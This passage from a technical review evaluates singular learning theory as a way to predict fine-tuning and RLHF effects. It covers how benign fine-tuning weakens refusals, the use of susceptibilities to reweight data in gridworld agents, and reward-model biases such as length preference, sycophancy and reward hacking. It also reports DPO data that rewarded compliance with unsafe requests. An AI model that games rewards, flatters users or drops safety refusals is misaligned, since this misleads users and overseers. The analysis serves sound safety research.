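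Springer and colleagues derive that, early in fine-tuning, the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by at least 16. This growth is smooth but could easily look like a sudden failure.

The damage they call inevitable is certain only when the conditions hold, and the third condition is an assumption about the fine-tuning task. The law may also apply only briefly or not at all. If the first step has a small component ε in the sensitive directions, the theorem guarantees movement of at least γt²/2 − εt, minus terms of order t³, where γ is the strength of the turning. This bound is positive only after t = 2ε/γ, and the short-time approximation may have broken down by then.

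Their experiments test other parts of the theory. For two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, they estimated F and found that its eigenvalues fell off steeply, as the first condition requires. But they used only 100 safe answers, with one gradient per answer, so their estimate could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096. Some of the drop therefore comes from the small sample.

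They also calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each fine-tuned model and compared it with a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the overlap score separated bad medical and risky financial advice from ordinary harmless data, but it failed for one selected set of ordinary instructions. In models fine-tuned with LoRA, it had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Since calculating the score requires the fine-tuned weights, it could predict the result of a safety test but not of fine-tuning itself.

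| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |

Springer and colleagues say that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but by their own scores, Llama became no more harmful when they used LoRA on summaries or maths. Maths problems did nearly as much damage to Qwen as risky financial advice, but far less to Llama. These scores are for finished models, so they can't be used to test the fourth-power law, which would require measuring harmfulness at many points in a single training run.

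### What the LLC could add to curvature

Where the quadratic approximation holds, the exact LLC would probably add little, because the LLC does not measure how steep the sensitive directions are. Singularities could matter where F is zero. At the centre of the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂², the curvature is zero in every direction, so the theory of Springer and colleagues predicts no damage to leading order. Changing either weight alone is harmless, but changing both by 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.06. If refusals had this structure, each of two fine-tuning changes would leave them intact on its own, but the two together would weaken them. Curvature alone would not reveal this, though nobody has shown that refusals in a language model work this way.

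The free energy formula does not explain the loss of refusals very well either. Harmless data contain no dangerous requests, so weights that affect only refusals do not change the training loss. Models that refuse and models that do not can therefore lie in the same flat region and have the same LLC on the training data. The proportion of that region where the model still refuses affects only the formula's constant terms. The formula could favour one outcome more strongly only if the weights involved in refusing also affected ordinary answers.

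### Predictions and explanations after the fact

The table applies the four criteria to the main explanations.

| Explanation | Stated before the result? | Could it have failed? | Did it beat simpler rivals? | Tested on a fine-tuned language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy, for emergent misalignment | No | Not until someone specifies the LLC gap | Untested | No |
| Free energy, for weaker refusals | No | It gives no definite prediction | Untested | No |
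| Distance from the training data (Li and colleagues) | Only in the paper that confirmed it | Yes | Partly, since open-endedness may explain some of it | Yes |
| Persona subspace (Nadaf) | Partly, since Nadaf fixed the subspace before fine-tuning | Yes | It beat a random subspace | Yes, on one model |
| Curvature of the safety loss (Springer and colleagues) | Only in the paper that tested it | Yes, but the growth law is untested | Not compared | Yes, with mixed results |

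Among SLT researchers, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues came closest to a forecast when they argued that training may favour a simple solution over the intended one. Their argument is compatible with emergent misalignment, but it is equally compatible with the ten open models that did not consistently develop it. It also does not identify which data sets will have broad effects, whereas Li and colleagues can rank individual prompts by risk before fine-tuning begins. To compete with that method, SLT researchers would have to estimate the LLCs of the narrow and general solutions for several data sets, then publish a forecast of which data sets will cause broad misalignment before anyone tests the fine-tuned models.

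## Predicting how a change in training data changes an agent

Developers steer fine-tuning mostly by adding, removing or reweighting training examples. A theory that could forecast the effect of such a change would be useful even without a reliable absolute scale for the LLC, because the forecast needs only a direction and a ranking of examples. It would also be easy to test by retraining on the changed data. SLT researchers make these forecasts with susceptibilities, a concept adapted from physics, where a magnet's susceptibility measures how strongly its magnetisation responds to a weak external field.

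### From a data change to a covariance

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain the method from the beginning. It starts with some quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a single example. Write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the posterior near the trained model. Now replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with examples of some other kind, so that the loss becomes

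L_h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w),

where L′ is the loss on the new examples. The posterior shifts, and ⟨φ⟩ shifts with it. The susceptibility χ is the initial rate of that shift, divided by nβ:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0.

Measuring this directly would take a fresh round of sampling for every data change. But the posterior depends on h only through the factor exp(−nβ L_h), and differentiating that factor gives

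χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where the covariance is over the original posterior. Researchers can therefore run SGLD around the trained model, record φ and the loss on each example at every sampled setting of the weights, and calculate how the two vary together. If φ tends to be high where the loss on an example is low, giving that example more weight will raise ⟨φ⟩.

As an example, suppose a model has a single weight w, with loss ½(w − 1)² on examples of type A and ½(w + 1)² on examples of type B. With equal numbers of each, the average loss is ½w² + ½, so the posterior is centred on zero with variance 1/(nβ). To predict how w shifts as type A becomes more common, let φ = w. Then L′ − L = −w, so χ is the variance of w. Suppose nβ is 100 and the sampler draws −0.15, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.15 from the original posterior. Their variance is 0.01, and multiplying by nβ gives a predicted shift of 1 × h.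 This is correct, because the mixed loss L_h is lowest at w = h.

In a network, φ is usually the excess loss when only one part varies and the rest stays fixed. The LLC estimate for that part is nβ times the average of this excess loss, so researchers interpret the susceptibility of φ as the change in the part's complexity when an example becomes more common.

### Patterning

The calculation also works backwards. With many examples and several parts of a network, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, which has a row for each part and a column for each example. Leaving out factors of nβ, a small data change dh shifts the posterior averages by

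dμ = χ dh.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a wanted shift dμ and solve for the smallest data change that should produce it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. Choosing the data change this way is called patterning. In the one-weight model, moving the average of w to 0.1 requires h = 0.1, which means raising the share of type A from 50 to 55 per cent.

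Inverting the matrix magnifies errors in weak responses. If the true response is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.02, the calculated data change is half what it should be. An error of 0.01 in a response of 1 hardly matters. Elliott and Murfet therefore recommend damping the weak responses.

Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on the 3-million-parameter language model that Greenblatt and Murfet had argued about. They estimated the susceptibility of each of its 16 attention heads to each token in a large sample of training text. The second-strongest pattern in the resulting matrix linked tokens that continue a repeated passage to the heads that copy such passages. They then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each multiplier. A multiplier of 0 almost entirely prevented the copying heads from forming, and multipliers of 2 and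 4 made them form earlier. Models trained with a multiplier of 1 had one or two copying heads, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

This success is unsurprising, because a model that gets no credit for continuing repeated passages will probably not learn to do it. A developer who knew what the heads did could have searched the text for repetitions and down-weighted them without any sampling. Wang and Murfet do not report a comparison with this simpler method.

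Their second experiment is more interesting because the answer was less obvious. They trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training set leaves out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore fit the training set perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because a model that counts accepts them all.

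Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training examples in models that had learned the nesting rule and in models that had learned the counting rule, and looked for examples that affected the two kinds of model differently. In one group, the brackets were almost correctly nested, but with two surplus closing brackets at the end. In the other, the numbers of opening and closing brackets were almost equal, differing by two. Based on the susceptibilities, adding examples from the first group should make the nesting rule more complex, and adding examples from the second should make the counting rule more complex. Wang and Murfet replaced other training examples with ones from these groups and trained 100 new models on each resulting data set. Both rules classify every added example the same way.

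| Added examples | Predicted effect on the LLC | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Rises for the nesting rule | Rose for the nesting rule | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Rises for the counting rule | Fell for both, and more for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

All 100 models learned to count when trained with almost-nested examples, and more models learned to check the nesting when trained with almost-equal examples. Both shifts were in the predicted direction and seem hard to guess from the task alone. But the second shift didn't happen the way Wang and Murfet had planned, since the counting rule's LLC fell when it should have risen.

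They suggest that the added examples changed the data too much for a linear approximation, which is plausible because the examples replaced about a third of the training set. The definition of a susceptibility may also be partly responsible. It keeps φ fixed at the old excess loss, whereas an LLC estimate on the new data averages the new loss. Suppose a single weight w has a loss of w² on the old data and 2w² on the new, with this experiment's sampler settings of nβ = 100 and γ = 500. The new data narrow the posterior, so nβ times the average of w² falls from 0.143 to 0.111, and the susceptibility is negative. But the LLC estimate rises from 0.143 to 0.222, because it now averages 2w². This can't be the whole explanation, since the almost-nested examples moved the LLC as predicted, but it does show that the sign of a susceptibility doesn't reliably predict the sign of the change in the LLC.

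### Removing starting states from an agent's training

A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed data set, because it generates its own experience. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies how often training episodes begin from each starting state. It replaces the loss with the regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The agent is a simulated mouse that moves from square to square on an 11 × 11 grid, a kind of environment called a gridworld. It first moves up and left at random, then learns to head for the top-left corner, where the cheese often is, and finally learns to head for the cheese wherever it is.

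In the first phase the mouse ignores what it sees, and from many starting states its moves can never take it to the cheese. A small group of these states had susceptibilities about four times as large as the others'. In this group, either the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse is on the left edge, or the cheese is just below that corner and the mouse is on the top edge. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these states helped the agent reach the final phase later. They retrained agents without these states and, as a control, others without the mirror-image states around the bottom-right corner.

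| Removed from training | Runs | In the final phase by step 5,000 | In the final phase by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Flagged states | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

The effect is much larger than the expected variation between random seeds. At the end of training, the 95 per cent interval is 58 to 76 per cent for the flagged states and 83 to 95 per cent for the control. The effect is also large for a small intervention. The flagged group contains only about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting states and would normally supply fewer than one training episode in 1,000.

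A simple explanation for why these states matter is that they are where a corner-seeking agent can most easily discover that the cheese gives the reward. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up next to the cheese, so one stray step to the right (or down) reaches it. In the mirror-image states, no single stray step does, so the control does not distinguish the susceptibility account from this one. Someone who understood the task could have listed the same states by asking where a single mistake leads to the reward. Nobody can make such a list for a language model by looking at a grid, so a measurement that found the equivalent cases automatically would be valuable.

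The prediction also went beyond what the formula covers. A susceptibility describes how the posterior around the current weights responds to a small data change, but not whether a training run will later leave that region. It was reasonable to hypothesize that the agent would later need the states that already affect the weights, and the experiment supports this, but the hypothesis does not follow from the mathematics.

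### Steering the agent

In a second set of experiments, Elliott and colleagues tested whether susceptibilities reveal how a trained agent works. They trained 101 agents with the mouse and the cheese placed uniformly at random, so that no direction was special. In 80 of them, the susceptibilities still singled out one or two compass directions, which varied from run to run. In one agent, for example, states with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese formed a separate cluster with low susceptibilities. They interpret this as a sign that the agent handles that direction with a simpler, more specialised routine, which should be harder to disrupt.

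To test this, they recorded the network's activations in some position, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and recorded them again. They then added larger and larger multiples of the difference to the original activations until the mouse stopped moving towards the cheese. The multiple needed to stop it measures how well the agent resists steering. The table compares flagged directions with the others in the 79 runs that gave valid measurements.

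| Layer steered | Mean extra resistance of flagged directions | Runs in which flagged directions were harder to steer |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional block | −0.025 | 37% |
| Second convolutional block | +0.009 | 54% |
| Third convolutional block | +0.073 | 68% |
| First feedforward layer | +0.080 | 72% |
| Second feedforward layer | +0.076 | 76% |

In the three later layers, flagged directions were clearly harder to steer on average, though even in the best layer about a quarter of runs showed the opposite. In the first block, they were easier to steer on average.

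The training data could also influence which direction the agent singled out. In uniform training, "right" was the only flagged direction in about 15 per cent of runs. This rose to 60 of 100 runs when Elliott and colleagues drew an extra 20 per cent of episodes from states with the mouse to the right of the cheese, and to 77 when they drew an extra 30 per cent. The steering effect was also much more consistent from run to run in the 20 per cent group.

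They offer one more piece of evidence, but it is weaker than it appears. They averaged the regret for each direction over SGLD samples. Early in the final phase, this average and the susceptibilities ranked the directions similarly, with mean rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.87 in two groups of agents. But their formula for a part's susceptibility already contains the average regret for a starting state over samples of the whole network, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every state. The formula therefore produces some of the agreement, even though they used separate sampling runs.

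### Predictions that failed

By the end of training, the susceptibility clusters had almost disappeared. The test that flagged directions in 80 of 101 agents early on flagged them in only 2 of 97 at the end. But the difference in steering grew. Directions flagged early had a mean extra resistance of 0.076 at the time and 0.127 at the end of training. The difference should have faded if the clusters reflected a specialised routine that the agent gradually simplified away. Flags from the end of training, found with a much looser test, did not reliably predict resistance, so susceptibilities detected the cause of the resistance only temporarily.

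In another failure, susceptibilities added only a little to the predictions of a fixed rule for agents that saw the cheese in the corner in half of their episodes. In nearly all of these runs, the mouse was harder to steer when it started to the right of the cheese or below it. The mean difference was 0.25 in the 41 runs where the susceptibilities flagged those directions at the end of training, and 0.17 in the 63 where they did not. A rule that always predicts more resistance in those directions needs no sampling and does about as well as the susceptibilities. At the start of the final phase, the rule explained 25.0 per cent of the variation in resistance, and susceptibilities explained 25.2 per cent. Combining the rule with a second version of the susceptibilities, measured on uniformly distributed starting states, explained 28.0 per cent. By the end of training, the rule alone explained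 42.0 per cent and the best combination 45.0 per cent. These percentages are adjusted for the number of predictors.

The third result was the opposite of what was predicted, and Elliott and colleagues have no explanation for it. Heading for the corner already works when the mouse starts to the right of the cheese or below it, so an agent that has been through the corner-seeking phase might keep that simple routine for those states. Agents that skip the phase should then show a smaller difference, but they showed a larger one. The mean extra resistance was 0.193 in the 25 runs that skipped the phase and 0.111 in the 79 that did not. By the end of training, the means were 0.297 and 0.176.

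Finally, they tried patterning. They calculated the change in starting states that should alter the distance between the clusters, and trained agents with that change. They describe the attempt as informal and say the results were not clear enough to pursue. Patterning would be the most useful part of the programme for a developer, but its two successes were in supervised learning, and one relied on people recognising what the selected examples had in common and generating more of them.

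To their credit, the researchers published these failures, so readers can see that the successful prediction about starting states was one of several and that the others did worse.

### Influence functions for single examples

The simplest susceptibility takes φ to be the loss on one example and asks how it responds to giving more weight to another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, develop this version, which they define as

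BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), ℓⱼ(w)),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on examples i and j. If the two losses rise and fall together across the samples, training more on example i should lower the loss on example j.

Statisticians have answered the same question since the 1970s with classical influence functions, which use the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ of the two losses and the Hessian H, the matrix of the training loss's curvatures:

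IF(i, j) = −gⱼᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

A neural network has directions in which the curvature is zero, so H has no inverse. Researchers therefore add a small constant to every curvature and approximate H block by block. The best-known method of this kind, EK-FAC, leaves an error that more data can't remove, and it works only for certain types of layer. The Bayesian version doesn't need the inverse, but it has the usual problems of SGLD.

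This is the only part of the programme that researchers have compared with an established method. Kreer and colleagues report that their Bayesian method predicts the effects of retraining a model on altered data as well as the best classical approximations do, and often better than other strong ones. On an image classifier, the two approaches identified similar or identical training images as the most influential. On the language model Pythia-2.8B, the Bayesian method linked words to their translations and synonyms, and "3" to "three".

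Which method needs less compute depends on the job. EK-FAC requires a large initial computation that grows with the cube of a layer's width, so it is more worthwhile when a researcher can reuse the result for many queries. The Bayesian method has no such step, but it must run the model on all the examples of interest for every SGLD sample. The same runs also give the influence of every token on every other token, which would take EK-FAC a separate calculation per token.

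These results are weaker evidence about singularities than one might expect. Elliott and Murfet show that for regular models, the susceptibility agrees with the classical influence function to leading order. The covariance formula holds for any posterior, regular or singular, because deriving it only requires differentiating an exponential. Good predictions from it are therefore evidence that sampling around a trained model describes how training responds to data, but not evidence for Watanabe's free energy formula. This is consistent with Vaintrob's view of the field's other measurements.

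### Larger models and the cost of reinforcement learning

Model size is no longer the main obstacle for language modelling. As Elliott and colleagues note, Murfet's group has estimated susceptibilities for Pythia-1.4B, which is nearly 500 times the size of the model in the patterning experiment. But the group was looking for interpretable structure in a trained model and did not test a prediction by retraining.

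Patterning takes much more compute than measurement. Wang and Murfet estimate that training their 3-million-parameter model took about 15 million forward passes (runs of the model on one text), and that computing the susceptibilities for reweighting its data took 7.7 billion, or about 500 times as many. For a fixed set of examples, they expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because training compute grows with the square of model size while the compute for measuring one checkpoint grows only in proportion to it. But if developers want a weight for every token, and the training set grows with the model, both grow with the square and the ratio stays about the same. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

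Fine-tuning is an easier case because the data sets are small. Wang and Murfet drew 1,200 samples for each head. At that rate, measuring 10,000 examples would take 12 million forward passes for each part of the network. This is roughly 100 times the compute needed to fine-tune on those examples for three epochs, but a tiny fraction of what pretraining a large model takes.

Reinforcement learning increases the computation needed for each sampled setting of the model's weights. In language modelling, a single forward pass gives the loss on every token of a text. To estimate the regret, a researcher has to run the agent for enough episodes to average out chance. For RLHF, the model would have to write new answers token by token at every sampled setting, and a reward model would have to score them. Researchers can reuse old answers by reweighting them according to how much more or less likely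 they have become, but the reweighting factors soon become very large or very small. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes 5 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely.

The gridworld avoids this problem because it is small enough for the regret to be calculated exactly. Sampling still used the most compute. Training one agent took about 4 GPU-hours, while a full set of measurements at a single checkpoint took more than four times as long, with 35 sampling runs averaging half a GPU-hour each. Elliott and colleagues estimate that the whole study used about 3,000 GPU-hours for training and 9,000 for sampling. They propose substitutes for the regret that would take less compute, such as a network trained to predict future reward, but have not tested them. They also suggest applying the method to reward models, which would avoid the need to generate answers.

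### Measured against the challenge

The experiment that removed starting states is the closest thing in this literature to the kind of prediction Murfet offered Greenblatt. Elliott and colleagues used measurements from the first phase to identify the states, removed them from the training data, and compared the result with a control. The prediction could easily have failed, as several of their others did. But they published it together with its result, so there is no dated forecast to check. The bracket experiment has the same strength and weakness.

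Comparisons with simpler methods have given mixed results. Bayesian influence functions are competitive with classical influence functions. A fixed rule about directions predicts resistance to steering about as well as susceptibilities do. Nobody has compared the flagged starting states with a list of near misses.

None of these experiments retrained a fine-tuned language model. The agent has about 197,000 parameters and learned from scratch. Fine-tuning would also make the method harder to apply because susceptibilities, like the LLC, are hard to interpret away from a minimum. A pretrained model is close to a minimum for web text but usually not for the instructions it is about to learn. If a developer measures susceptibilities before fine-tuning, there is still time to change the data, but the meaning of the measurements is doubtful. Susceptibilities are easier to interpret after fine-tuning,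 but then they can only be used to predict the effect of a second round of training.

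## Why reward models favour long answers

Reward models are the part of RLHF that Watanabe's free energy formula covers directly, and the subject of the only specific claim SLT researchers have made about RLHF. Many reward models give long answers and lists higher scores than they deserve. In their paper on the regret landscape, Elliott and colleagues suggest that such a model may have learned a simple correlation instead of a more complex representation of quality. If the simple correlation fits the human comparisons about as well as the complex representation would, the formula predicts that training will favour it.

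In their paper on susceptibilities, Elliott and colleagues add that preference datasets are small compared with pretraining data, and that a bias towards simplicity matters most when data are scarce. They suggest the same explanation fits sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people wanted).

### The dataset size at which the cue should lose

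Suppose a reward model trains on 50,000 comparisons, and a solution that relies on the cue has a loss 0.005 higher per comparison than one that relies on quality. The higher loss adds 250 to the cue solution's free energy. Since log 50,000 is about 10.8, the cue solution still has the lower free energy if its LLC is lower by more than about 23. If its LLC is lower by 30, the quality solution has the lower free energy once there are more than about 66,600 comparisons.

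Researchers can test this claim because reliance on the cue should end fairly abruptly at a dataset size they can calculate in advance. To calculate it, they would first have to train one reward model to each solution and measure each model's loss and LLC on the same comparisons. Nobody appears to have done this, so the numbers above are only illustrative.

The loss gap can't be as small as 0.005 if the reward model uses length alone. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that the longer answer is preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of comparisons in open preference datasets. At 60 per cent, a reward model based only on which answer is longer can reach a loss of 0.673, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing. A reward model that matches the human choice 75 per cent of the time, with equal confidence each time, has a loss of 0.562.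 With 50,000 comparisons, the length rule would be favoured only if its LLC were lower by more than about 510. A more realistic comparison is between two reward models that both judge quality, one of which also rewards length.

### Does rewarding length improve the fit?

Elliott and colleagues' argument holds only if a reward model that uses the cue fits the data slightly worse than one that doesn't, since otherwise more data would never remove the cue. The rival explanation is that people choose longer answers more often, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher fits better. Suppose the longer of two equally good answers wins 55 per cent of the time. On such pairs, a reward model that uses length can reach a loss 0.005 lower than one that ignores it. This gap is as large as the one in the first example, but here it favours the model that uses length, and its effect grows with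 the dataset.

The free energy formula gives a different forecast in each case:

| | Rewarding length fits worse | Rewarding length fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding length is simpler | Bias ends above a certain dataset size | Bias at every size |
| Ignoring length is simpler | No bias at any size | Bias begins above a certain dataset size |

The small-data claim corresponds to the top left cell, and it isn't obvious that either of its conditions holds. The biased model might be simpler, if length replaces some difficult part of judging quality, or more complex, if the network has to compute length as well. The raw win rate of longer answers doesn't show which column applies, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Researchers would need to know how often people choose the longer of two answers that are otherwise equally good.

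*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work that supports the rival explanation. In this work, a reward model can keep relying on a cue even with unlimited comparisons, because the reliance comes from the distribution of the data. Winning answers may contain more of the cue, or the cue may correlate with real quality and share its predictive power.

However, enough data would drive the reward model's weight on length to zero if people judged only by quality, with the kind of noise that the model's loss assumes, and the model could represent quality exactly. This would happen even if longer answers usually won. The bias survives if people reward length itself, or if the model measures quality imperfectly and length supplies some of what it misses. In those cases, the bias should level off above zero as the dataset grows, whereas the small-data claim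 implies that it should vanish.

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue, and to pick the winner at random. If a reward model gives the longer answer a 60 per cent chance of winning, its loss on each tie is 0.020 higher than that of a model that doesn't use length. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties would raise its average loss by 0.005 relative to the other model's. Experimenters could use ties to set the loss gap between the two solutions instead of having to find it.

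### Evidence from trained reward models

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the bias by training a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, and testing it on RM-Bench, which presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The reward model preferred the correct answer 87.6 per cent of the time when that answer had the richer style, 70.6 per cent when the styles matched, and only 42.4 per cent, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer had the richer style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists similar biases towards multiple paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

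Singhal and colleagues also found that reward models turn the mild imbalance in the data into a strong correlation between length and score. This may reflect a preference for simple cues, but noisy labels could also produce it. A reward model that had learned only length would score answers entirely by length, even if the longer answer won only 60 per cent of the time.

The small-data part of the argument doesn't need SLT. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also notes that limited comparisons cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. SLT adds a way to predict which alternative wins, but a result in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) makes it harder to apply. The paper reports that reward models overgeneralise easily detected differences such as length, memorise the training pairs that break the pattern, and fall back on the pattern for unfamiliar answers.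 A length rule with many memorised exceptions can fit the training set well, but the exceptions might raise its LLC above that of a solution based on quality. If so, simplicity would not explain why training finds the length-based solution.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that reward models can also favour short answers. They gave five reward models school maths questions with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171, then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. The oldest model chose it no more often than chance when it was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct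 one was long.

Three of the five belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million. With that many comparisons, a cue with a loss gap of 0.005 would need an LLC advantage of about 7,600 to survive. The formula can therefore explain why the old bias disappeared, but not why the opposite bias replaced it. Overcorrected data would explain both. Since the developers changed the size and content of the data together, these models don't isolate the effect of size.

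Fein and colleagues also divide biases by complexity, but their measure is unrelated to the LLC. They call a bias low-complexity if removing one direction from the model's activations mostly corrects it. Length bias meets this test but sycophancy does not, although Elliott and colleagues explain both the same way. LLC estimates could show whether sycophancy is a simple solution in the sense the free energy formula requires.

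### Forecasting the cues from the data

If the bias comes from the data, researchers should be able to find it there before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for Dolci, an open preference dataset, without using SLT. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret, to look for groups of features that distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

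The differences in the data predicted the changes in the model's answers with an R² of 0.9. The prominent features included formatting and an "assistant-like" tone. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² of 0.58). The method also showed that some chosen answers complied with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO.

The test prompts came from Dolci, so the high R² shows that the model learned the cues in its data, but not that it applied them to unfamiliar prompts. The result also doesn't rule out a preference for simplicity. If two cues are equally common in the chosen answers, the model may still learn the simpler one more strongly. An LLC estimate would be useful if it predicted which features changed more than expected from the data alone.

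### Removing the bias with susceptibilities

Wang and colleagues used patterning, an SLT method, to correct their Gemma reward model. Until then, patterning had worked only in small models on synthetic tasks. They measured how each training pair affected the losses on the three kinds of RM-Bench comparison described above, labelled easy, normal and hard. They used these measurements to reweight the training pairs in a way that should make the model worse on the easy comparisons and better on the hard ones, then retrained it with five random seeds. A second version set separate targets for each subject.

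| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between easy and hard fell from 45 points to 17. This is probably the most practical result that SLT research has produced for RLHF. The weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and partly worked for Llama 3.1 8B. Each weight belongs to a particular comparison, so Wang and colleagues could trace a loss of accuracy on safety questions to a small class of training pairs.

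The targets and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, and accuracy there fell slightly. SteerRM, a rival method that changes a reward model's activations without retraining it, gained up to 13.2 points on the hard part. Patterning gained 14.2, but on a different model. Comparing patterning on the same model with a simple rule, such as giving less weight to pairs in which the longer answer won, would show how much the sampling adds.

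The experiment gives little support to the small-data claim, because the bias shrank even though the number of comparisons stayed the same. Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the data and the learning process together, because style predicts the chosen answer in the training set. They also take the successful transfer between models as a sign that the weights reflect something about the data.

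### From the reward model to the assistant

A reward model affects users only through the language model that trains on its scores. As described earlier, the best distribution under the RLHF objective is the starting distribution π₀ reweighted by the exponentiated reward, with κ setting the strength of the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat it as a Bayesian posterior over answers. For a given prompt, it is

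π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/κ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

average r − κ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = κ log Z − κ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best distribution is π*. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring answer.

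The formula shows how RLHF can magnify a mild bias. If a reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers a 60 per cent chance of winning, it scores that answer 0.41 higher. At the optimum, RLHF multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 when κ is 1, by 58 when κ is 0.1 and by about 640 million when κ is 0.02. These multipliers are the same whether the cue is simple or complex.

Penalising length directly can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with κ at 0.02 and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that one cannot tell from scores on a fixed set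 of answers whether a correction removed a bias or shifted the pressure to another one, so a better score on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee a better assistant.

Some researchers describe this reweighting as minimising a "free energy", but this free energy is a sum over answers, not parameters. It doesn't involve the LLC or the number of training examples, so it can't predict a switch at a particular dataset size.

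### Does the reinforcement learning theorem cover RLHF?

Elliott and colleagues prove their version of the free energy formula for a posterior over weights proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nG(w)), where G is the regret, estimated from n episodes. In RLHF, an episode is one prompt and the model's answer to it. Nobody appears to have published a check of whether the KL-penalised objective meets the theorem's conditions, so the comparison here is only informal reasoning.

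| Condition | Reward alone | Reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for an episode does not depend on the weights | Met | Not met |
| No possible episode beats the best expected reward from its starting point | Met for plain text | Not met |
| Some setting of the weights is optimal | Met only approximately | Met if the model can represent π* |

Plain text helps because each new token changes the context in a completely predictable way, as Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. An assistant that uses tools with unpredictable outputs could violate the second condition even without a penalty. The third condition holds only approximately when reward is the only objective, because a language model gives every answer some probability. It can therefore approach the policy of always giving the best answer but never reach it.

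The penalty causes the other two failures. With it, the effective reward is r(y) − κ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which changes whenever the model does. The regret for a single answer is then κ log(π(y)/π*(y)), which is negative for any answer that the model gives less often than π* does. For example, if π* gives two answers equal probability and the model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, their regrets are 0.59κ and −1.61κ. Averaged over the model's answers, the regret is still positive, at 0.37κ, but the theorem requires every regret to be at least zero.

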